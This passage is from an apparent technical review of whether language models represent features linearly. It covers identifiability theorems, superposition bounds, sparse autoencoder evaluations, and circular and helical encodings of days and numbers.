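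Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed in 2021 that if two models have the same predictions and the same number of dimensions, and the vectors of one model span the whole space, then an invertible linear map converts the activations of one model into those of the other. Marconato and colleagues drop the requirements that the vectors span the space and that the dimensions match. They prove that the linear map still exists, but only between the parts of the two spaces that affect the predictions. For example, if every unembedding vector has zero as its third coordinate, the third coordinate of the activations has no effect on the predictions, so it could be any function of the input, including a strongly nonlinear one.

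"All or None" applies this to linear properties, which it defines through questions. Suppose we append the question "What is the written language?" to a sentence such as "All roads lead to Rome." The model answers from its activation for the whole string. It represents the question linearly if an affine map takes the activation for the sentence alone to the part of the whole string's activation that determines the answer. A linear probe on the sentence's activation can then predict how the model would answer. If the directions involved lie within the parts of the space that affect predictions, then either every model with the same predictions has this property or none does.

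This result explains why linear properties could recur across models, but it leaves open whether they arise in the first place. It would hold equally well for a nonsensical pattern among random strings. It also requires the models to share a vocabulary and make exactly the same predictions on every possible text. Real models trained on similar data make only similar predictions, and the theorem doesn't limit how much their activations can differ in that case.

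Models also show more linear structure in practice than the theorem guarantees. The theorem requires parallel differences to stay parallel only in the parts of the space that affect predictions. Large distortions elsewhere would hide these parallel differences in plots of the directions along which the vectors vary most, yet researchers often see them in such plots. Marconato and colleagues suggest that actual models may use all their dimensions, or that the architecture or training method favours tidier solutions. The implicit bias that Jiang and colleagues describe is one candidate explanation.

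### Does prediction recover human concepts?

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask whether the concepts that generate text can be found in a model's activations up to a linear map. As in Jiang and colleagues' theory, hidden concepts produce the text, but here a concept can have any finite number of values, and several combinations of concepts can produce the same words. Under their conditions, the final activation is approximately

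λ(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithms of the probabilities of all possible concept combinations, given the context, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. The activation encodes how probable each combination is, not simply which one is true.

Each row of A sums to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry of ℓ(x) doesn't change Aℓ(x), and only differences between logarithms matter. If two contexts differ in just one yes-or-no concept, their activations therefore differ by the change in its log-odds times a fixed vector, which gives the concept a single direction. A concept with seven values has six independent log-odds and could take up to six dimensions. The result therefore supports linear readout more broadly than it supports the strong form's single direction for each feature.

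The conditions are demanding. The context and the next token together must almost completely determine the concepts. There must also be a set of tokens, one more than the number of dimensions in the activation, whose unembedding differences are linearly independent. Liu and colleagues argue that this is easy to satisfy. But they also require that swapping one of these tokens for another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. They think this is plausible because each token depends on only a few concepts. Pairs like "king" and "queen" seem to violate this condition, since they differ in what they imply about sex, but the proof does not need every token to satisfy it.

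In simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the text carried more information about them, which fits the theory. Liu and colleagues also tested several families of language models, including Pythia and LLaMA-2, on the 27 word-pair concepts that Jiang and colleagues used. They trained a classifier for each concept and compared its weights with the concepts' difference vectors. The weights lined up with the vector for the same concept and were close to orthogonal to the others. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs that defined the difference vectors, so some alignment was to be expected. Lee and colleagues also point out, about similar findings, that even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

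### The gap between the last layer and the middle layers

The results of Jiang, Marconato, Liu and their colleagues all concern the activation just before the unembedding, but experiments often find the clearest linear structure much earlier. In Othello-GPT, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent accuracy by the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues list studies in which probes and steering for sentiment and political perspective worked best in the middle layers. Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025) found the same for behaviours including persuasion, refusal and truthfulness, with the best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Several of the nonlinear encodings that Lee and colleagues list come from the last layer, where we would least expect them under the theory.

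The theorems do not automatically apply to earlier layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. A middle layer of Othello-GPT could have one direction for whether a square's disc belongs to the player about to move, and another for whose turn it is. A later layer could multiply the two and write the disc's colour along a new direction. Colour would then be linearly encoded in the later layer but not in the middle one, with no effect on the predictions.

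Part of the answer may be that each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. If a middle layer writes a feature along a direction that the unembedding uses, and later layers don't change the activation along that direction, the feature will still be there at the end. The logit lens provides some evidence for this. It applies the unembedding to middle-layer activations, and the result often resembles the model's final prediction. This could at most explain why the middle layers are as linear as the last one, but they are often more linear.

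Another explanation for worse probe results near the output is that the last layers specialise. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier findings that the final layers become closely tuned to the training task, while the middle layers carry more general information. The sentiment of a review may matter a lot for the next paragraph but hardly at all for the next word, so a model could lose this information in its last layers. That loss would affect any readout, linear or not. Skean and colleagues (2025) offer a related account, based on information theory and geometry, of why middle layers often give better representations, but Lee and colleagues note that it does not explain why those representations are linear. Training data matters too, since factual relations are more often linear when the facts are frequent in the training text.

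A more direct argument is that linear encodings are easy for the next layer to read. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer starts by taking a dot product with the activation, so it can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step. Networks may favour encodings that are this easy to read, although Lee and colleagues call this idea largely speculative. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* complicates the argument by noting that a layer with a few thousand neurons makes only a few thousand such readings, far fewer than the number of features that could be stored. The layer therefore probably does more than extract features one at a time.

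In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make the stronger claim that the transformer architecture makes linear structure necessary. Transformers pass information through linear maps, both at the unembedding and where attention copies information from one token to another. Their theorem states that any feature a model decodes through such a map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. But their definition of a decodable feature already requires that a linear readout recover it. This implies that contexts with the same feature value have the same dot product with the readout vector, which leaves little to prove. Even the earlier parabola, which encodes x as (x, x²), meets the requirement. The theorem does not explain why a model would make a feature linearly decodable. Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not cover features that work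 through nonlinear steps, such as the choice of which tokens to attend to.

Their experiments on language models are more informative about the inner layers. They compared the output of individual attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, for a class name such as "France" and for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four tasks with LLaMA3-8B, the name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to descriptions of other classes in 86 to 98 percent of heads. Classifying descriptions by their similarity to the names, with no training, reached 84 percent accuracy for six kinds of animal and 52 percent for six emotions. These accuracies are for the best head on each task, so they overstate a typical head's performance. The experiments show that stable directions exist inside the model, but not that the architecture requires them.

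Saurez and colleagues tested whether linear structure depends on the linear unembedding. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced its linear unembedding with a small nonlinear network. In one run, this network got about 95 percent of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a model must develop linear structure if its readout is linear, but may or may not do so if its readout is nonlinear.

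This finding counts against their explanation for the middle layers. An activation that feeds into a nonlinear network is in the same position as a middle-layer activation, which later layers read partly through their nonlinear feed-forward parts. The model solved the task without a linear encoding there, so an encoding doesn't have to be linear if a nonlinear network reads it. Something else would then have to make the middle layers of large language models so linear, such as the training data, the training method or the need to store many features at once.

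## Is there room for every feature to have its own direction?

If every feature has its own direction, a language model needs far more directions than it has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, but it can write about many more people, places and topics than that. The directions can't all be orthogonal, so features must interfere to some extent, as in the pentagon described earlier. Whether there is enough room depends on how many features the model stores, how many are present at once and how later layers read them.

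### Nearly orthogonal directions

High-dimensional spaces contain a very large number of nearly orthogonal directions, and we can find them by choosing directions at random. Suppose we flip a coin to set each of a vector's d coordinates to either 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of d numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its typical size is 1/√d, which is about 0.7 in two dimensions but only 0.016 in 4,096.

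Large dot products are very rare. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the dot product is larger than μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). In 4,096 dimensions, with μ = 0.1, this is about one in 400 million. A set of m vectors has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and if the chance of a bad pair multiplied by the number of pairs is below 1, then some set has no bad pairs at all. This is the case as long as

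m < exp(dμ²/4)

For μ = 0.1, the formula allows 28,000 vectors that are all between 84 and 96 degrees apart. For μ = 0.2, it allows about 6 × 10¹⁷, with angles between 78 and 102 degrees. The number of vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions squares the number of vectors.

However, interference accumulates when several features are present. If we read a feature by taking the dot product with its direction, and k other features are present at strength 1, the error can be as large as kμ. With μ = 0.1 and ten other features, the error can reach 1, as large as the feature itself. Positive and negative contributions usually partly cancel, so for random directions the error is typically closer to √(k/d).

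### The cost of linear decoding

Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng derive bounds on this kind of storage in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They assume that features are represented linearly and ask how many more dimensions are needed to make them linearly accessible as well. There are m features, of which at most k are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The number of dimensions is enough if the decoder can recover every strength to within a tolerance ε, for every possible combination of k features.

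If the decoder can be nonlinear, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Results from 2006 show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover the strengths exactly when at most k of the m features are active. The decoder returns the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the activation.

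Linear decoding requires more dimensions than nonlinear decoding. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that, for m features of which k are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that the number must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling k roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear decoding.

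The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random vectors like those above, and it uses the same vector to write a feature and to read it. If every dot product between different vectors is below ε/k, then k features add an error of at most ε in total. Substituting ε/k for μ in the earlier formula gives the factor k².

The lower bound is harder to prove because the vectors for writing and reading a feature can differ. Suppose a model writes feature 1 with c₁ + 3a and feature 2 with c₂ + 3a, but reads them with c₁ + 3b and c₂ + 3b, where c₁, c₂, a and b are orthogonal unit vectors. Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's writing vector and 0 with the other's, so the readout is perfect, even though the two writing vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9. A proof of the lower bound therefore can't just show that some writing directions must be close together.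 If all the vectors have length close to 1, however, accurate linear readout does require different features to be nearly orthogonal.

The proof uses a table of the dot products between every reading vector and every writing vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries measure how much one feature interferes with reading another. The vectors have d dimensions, so the table's rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

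We now draw a line between the two members of each such pair. Every large group contains at least one line, so Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that there are enough lines for at least one reading vector to receive this much interference from 2k different features. At least k of these features push the reading in the same direction, so if those k are present together, the error exceeds ε.

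For a worked example, suppose a model has 10 million features and at most 64 are present at once, which is a common setting for sparse autoencoders. With a tolerance of 0.5, the bounds are as follows:

| Decoding | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k ln(m/k) | 765 × unknown constant |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | 11,800 × unknown constant |
| Linear, enough | 4k² ln(m)/ε² | 1.06 million |

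We can't tell whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for linear decoding, because of the unknown constants. The lower bound rules out 4,096 dimensions only if its constant is above about 0.35. The random construction, whose constant is known, guarantees that linear decoding works in 4,096 dimensions only if at most three features are present at once.

Guaranteeing accurate readings for every combination of features is demanding, but typical combinations are difficult too. With 64 random directions present at strength 1, the reading of an absent feature has a standard deviation of √(64/4096) = 0.125. A reading above 0.5 is more than four standard deviations above zero, which is rare for any given feature. Among 10 million features, though, we would expect about 300 such false readings, compared with 64 features actually present. Adding a constant to each reading and applying a nonlinear function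 such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) does not change the lower bound's form, even if the features only take the values 0 and 1.

These theorems prove that large-scale superposition is possible, but not that training finds such vectors. They assume linear representation and require the decoder to handle every combination of k features, although in real text some features often occur together and others almost never do. No one knows the true values of m and k for any large language model, and the figure of 64 is a setting researchers choose for their autoencoders.

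### How much do sparse autoencoders reconstruct?

Sparse autoencoders test whether real activations are close to sums of a few directions. The usual score is the share of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their average.

This score can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined language models in which a few tokens have extremely large values in a few coordinates. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction gets a high score even if it reproduces the rest badly. Delisle and Tan therefore also measured the error outside the dominant direction, using autoencoders with 64 active features. Some of their results were:

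| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the last figure for Qwen fell to 21.8 percent, while the other models improved only slightly. The autoencoders still did much better than principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Even with the best 64 components chosen separately for each activation, principal components left 47 percent of the remaining variance in Qwen and 59 percent in Llama unexplained. So a sparse sum of learned directions captures a lot of structure.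 The dictionaries were fairly small, with four times as many directions as dimensions. In a separate experiment, doubling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary reduced the unexplained share from 14.9 to 13.1 percent.

Variance explained is also an imperfect guide to which parts of the activations matter for the model's predictions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Qwen3 models with either 80 or 160 active features. Using 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but the model generally predicted text better when it ran on the reconstructions. A dominant direction like the one in Qwen-2.5-7B could produce this pattern. In *ReSAE* (2026), autoencoders trained after removing a linearly predictable part of the activations explained less variance than ordinary ones (78 to 86 percent, against 82 to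 90 percent), but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector, although the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent across autoencoders. The predictable part was smaller for larger dictionaries, as we would expect if it contained features that the smaller dictionaries had not learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant regardless of dictionary size, as long as the number of active features was the same.

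Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the unpredictable part had features that were somewhat harder to interpret, and it left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part was not just irrelevant noise.

The persistence of the unpredictable part of the error does not refute the strong hypothesis. An autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear, so its mistakes can be a nonlinear function of the activation even if every feature has a direction. A better method for choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the unpredictable part, which suggests that the encoder's choices are not the main cause. Other possible causes include a wrong dictionary, dense signals that no short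 sum of dictionary directions can reproduce, and features that need several dimensions.

### Does the dictionary match the model's own features?

Even perfect reconstruction would not show that the model uses the dictionary's directions. For example, the vector (1, 0) can be described as a single direction at strength 1 or as the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), each at strength 0.5. If an autoencoder only limits the number of active features, its training objective does not favor the first description when both fit within the limit.

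Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could recover the known features of artificial activations. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43 percent. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none, so success depends heavily on the method and the data.

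Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with ones in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. This is a serious problem for the scores, but it doesn't prove that the dictionaries learned nothing from training. In one version, each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable freedom to adapt to the data.

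Large autoencoders have not so far converged on one true set of features, which was Smith's test. Even after removing the dominant direction, Delisle and Tan found that only 44 to 68 percent of features had a close match in a second autoencoder trained on the same activations from a different random start. Part of the disagreement comes from the training objective. When they trained with a penalty on the total strength of the active features, 69 to 85 percent of features had a match, even without removing that direction. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than agreement with the model, because two autoencoders can share a bias.

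### The distances between orthogonal features

Giving every feature its own orthogonal direction makes features easy to separate, but it removes information about how they are related. For two unit vectors u and v, the squared distance is

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2(u · v)

If all the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, every pair is at distance √2, or about 1.41. Monday is then as far from Tuesday as it is from Paris. Making the directions only nearly orthogonal barely changes this, since dot products between −0.1 and 0.1 only allow distances between 1.34 and 1.48.

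A model can recover some of the lost structure by combining features. Suppose the activation for each weekday is the sum of a shared "weekday" direction and a direction for that day, and the activation for Paris is the sum of a "city" direction and a direction for Paris. If all these directions are orthogonal unit vectors, Monday is at distance √2 from Tuesday and 2 from Paris. Monday is now closer to other weekdays than to cities, but it is still as close to Thursday as to Tuesday. The distances therefore do not encode the order of the days, though the weights of later layers could.

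A different arrangement can work better for features that occur together. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network must store whether each is present. Each word that is present can add 1/√2 to the same dimension. When both are present, the activation is √2, and multiplying it by 1/√2 gives the correct reading of 1 for each word. Half of each reading comes from the other word, so the interference is useful. But if one word appeared alone, both readings would be 0.5.

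In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues studied this effect using real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia, and trained an autoencoder to compress these lists into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. Each word has its own direction, so we can compare the geometry with how often words occur together. January appears more often with February and December than with August. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder could still read the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal.

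Context even helped the network store rare words. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in 81 percent of the passages containing it, the other words improved the reconstruction by adding to the reading for "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the network's negative constant and ReLU suppressed false readings.

This structure depends on how scarce the dimensions are. With 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, and networks with six to ten dimensions placed them in opposite pairs. With 12 dimensions, the features were orthogonal. In the text models, clusters of related words also became weaker as the number of dimensions grew, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours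 the shared arrangement because sharing directions among correlated features needs smaller weights than giving each feature its own.

More room for features can therefore mean less information about their relations. The relations that remain reflect which words occur together, and these may not be the relations we care about. For example, "Christmas" lies near "December" because the words appear together, not because they are the same kind of thing. The model is also much simpler than a transformer, since it only reconstructs lists of words and doesn't predict the next word.

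Geometry can also come from the task, without any correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say where one of the 1,000 largest US cities lies relative to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities occurred together more often than others. The network encoded each city's coordinates along two directions, and a linear probe predicted the positions of cities it had not seen with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only these two directions in the cities' representations reduced the network's accuracy only from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them reduced it to 22 percent. In this network, cities share two directions instead of each needing its own, and their positions along those directions form a map.

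## Which features need more than one direction, or have no linear encoding?

A city's position takes two numbers, but a model can store it as two features, latitude and longitude, with one direction each. Other features are harder to split. Some language models place numbers on a helix, and several place the days of the week around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so it challenges only the idea that every feature has a single direction. Small recurrent networks can mark a token's position in a sequence by the length of a vector instead of its direction, which can make the position impossible to read out linearly. In one model, a direction that separates true answers from false ones reverses during some conversations.

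### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues propose a test for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that are either independent or a mixture. The parts are independent if p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), as with their example of the latitude and longitude of places. In a mixture, b stays at zero for some share of the inputs while a varies, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest. Their example is the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed, because only one of these directions is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift divides it in either of these ways.

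A continuous circle is irreducible. If a point on the unit circle has first coordinate 0.6, its second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. A straight line also meets the circle in at most two points, a negligible share of it. But seven separate points fail the strict test, because a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the days. In practice, Engels, Michaud and colleagues use two softer scores. The first is the minimum number of bits of information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. The weekdays in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, scored 0.95 bits and 47.5 percent, so nearly half the points lay close to one line, but typical groups of features looked even more reducible on both scores.

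The researchers found the circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could rebuild a circle from two directions at right angles, but both would have to be active for almost every point. The penalty on active features instead favours learning many directions spread around the circle, where neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity. So they grouped the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. GPT-2 had circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

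The researchers picked out these groups by eye before scoring them. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th for irreducibility, but months fell to 105th under another way of combining the two scores. The shapes were closer to cones than to flat circles, because another direction represented the feature's intensity and the radius grew with that intensity. This fits Olah's definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, where length represents intensity.

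A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic. If the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, four days after Friday is 4 + 4 = 8. No day has that number, so a model using a line would have to subtract 7. On a circle, Friday is at 4/7 of a turn, and adding another 4/7 gives 8/7, which is the same position as 1/7, or Tuesday.

Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" test whether models use the circles this way. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can have a circular encoding without being able to calculate with it.

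The researchers then changed the day represented inside Mistral and Llama. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the weekday token to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) on a circle, where α is the number of the day. They moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing the five leading principal components, but the comparison was uneven because replacing those components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still contain information about the old day.

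The autoencoder's plane, learned without weekday labels, was nearly as effective as the labelled probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, using the plane brought the average difference between the old answer's score and the new one's to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe. The researchers also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the model used the angle to determine the day.

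### One circular feature or seven ordinary ones?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They narrowed the title after other researchers objected, and explained in a footnote that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The linear probe in their own experiment reads both coordinates of the circle, which also shows that the circle is linear in this sense.

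The interventions don't settle whether "weekday" is one two-dimensional feature or seven features, each with a single direction, whose directions lie in the same plane. Moving an activation from Monday's point to Thursday's is the same operation on either description. The cosine and the sine could also be two features with a direction each, but rotating the axes by any angle gives another pair that works equally well, so nothing singles out these two as the model's own features.

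If a model represented values between the days, that would support a single continuous feature. In Mistral, the researchers found that "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. This was only a plot of positions, so it doesn't show that the model uses them to determine the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) runs a causal test by steering activations along a fitted ring and measuring the average hour the model predicts.

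The shape also matters for steering. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart on the circle, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, where the angle is a poor indicator of the day. A path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested language models on two cyclic tasks, weekdays and months, and two sequential ones, and recommends steering along the curve. If that is right, steering well requires more than knowing the plane, which is all a linear probe needs.

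### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in a task with no calendar. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent accuracy. In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, one direction increased roughly in line with the number, while other components repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The researchers therefore modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times the list

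a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They added the period of 100 partly because its component was large and partly because we count in base 10. The formula has four periods, so it describes four circles that share one line. With only one period, it would describe an ordinary helix, which goes round a single circle while moving along a line.

To add two numbers on a circle, a model can add their angles. For 27 + 58, the angles are as follows:

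| Period | 27 | 58 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° = 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° = 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 208.8° | 306° | 85 |

The last row gives the whole answer, but only if the angle is very accurate. On the circle with period 100, 84 and 85 are 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 2 degrees is enough to confuse them. The circle with period 10 spaces the last digits 36 degrees apart. Once that circle has fixed the last digit as 5, the circle with period 100 only has to separate 85 from 75 and 95, which are also 36 degrees away. Together the two circles tolerate errors of almost 18 degrees each. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise conjecture that models use circles for accuracy. Their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would add much less accurately if it used only the line, because that component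 is noisy. The formula still uses the line to distinguish numbers such as 5 and 105, which have the same position on all four circles.

To test the formula by patching, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the one the formula predicts for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The table compares the formula with replacing the full activation, with the activation's leading principal components, and with a polynomial in a. The formula, the principal components and the polynomial use the same number of terms, and each figure is for the best layer.

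| Task | Full activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86 percent of the full effect. The four circles without the line scored 6.83, so most of the effect came from the periodic components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so it's unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. But principal components did better than the helix on three of the six tasks, so the helix isn't a complete description of how GPT-J encodes numbers.

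Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. It is unclear how the model combines the angles. It could use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but this requires multiplying coordinates, and they could not isolate that multiplication in the model. They also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models do arithmetic with many neuron-level heuristics instead of one algorithm. The helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

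Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as further evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, but only the circles with periods 5, 10 and 100 support this, because each needs a plane. The line is an ordinary direction for a number's size. The component with period 2 also needs just one direction, because for whole numbers its cosine is 1 or −1 and its sine is always 0. A linear probe could read a number's size from the line, which would suggest a simple linear encoding, although the model relies mainly on the circles when it adds.

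Language models may have other curved encodings. Lee and colleagues list a spiral in LLaMA3-70B that encodes the elements of the periodic table. They classify both the spiral and the number helix as nonlinear, but a curve can lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and the number helix needs at most nine coordinates.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, report an encoding that is not linear even if a feature can span several directions. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector, the state, after each token. The GRUs had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them, so the state had to hold the whole sequence.

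The smallest networks gave each token one direction, whatever its position, and used the size of the vector to mark the position. Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the scales for positions one, two and three are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest component shows that the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the last token is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the larger components to reach the smaller ones.

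No linear probe can read the second token from this code. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so any linear probe amounts to a threshold on the first coordinate. That coordinate is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 when the second token is B, and 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 when it is A. These groups alternate, so no threshold separates them. The state is still a sum of directions, but a token has the same direction in every position, and only the strength differs. This is an extreme example of a state that is a sum of features even though a linear map can't read every one of them.

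To find out what the trained networks do, Csordás and colleagues first looked for a separate subspace for each position. They learned a rotation of the state, assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position, and swapped in the coordinates from another sequence. If the subspaces were right, the network would output the new token at that position. They then repeated the test for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and finally tried to change tokens by adding a difference of token vectors at a learned scale for each position. The share of sequences that came out exactly right was:

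| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

All the networks solved the original task at least 95 percent of the time, so even the smallest ones stored the sequence. The subspace method found linear subspaces in small networks that generated their output without seeing their previous outputs, so size alone does not explain its failure on the others. Neither linear nor ordinary nonlinear probes could decode the whole sequence at once from a 64-dimensional state, but a probe that decoded and removed one token at a time was about 98 percent accurate.

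The evidence that the small networks use an onion code is that the onion intervention worked on them and both linear alternatives failed. The intervention's success, shown in the bottom row of the table, is not enough on its own, because it also worked on the largest networks, which had a clean subspace for every position. Linear subspaces would be hard to fit in the small networks, since 30 tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30 directions.

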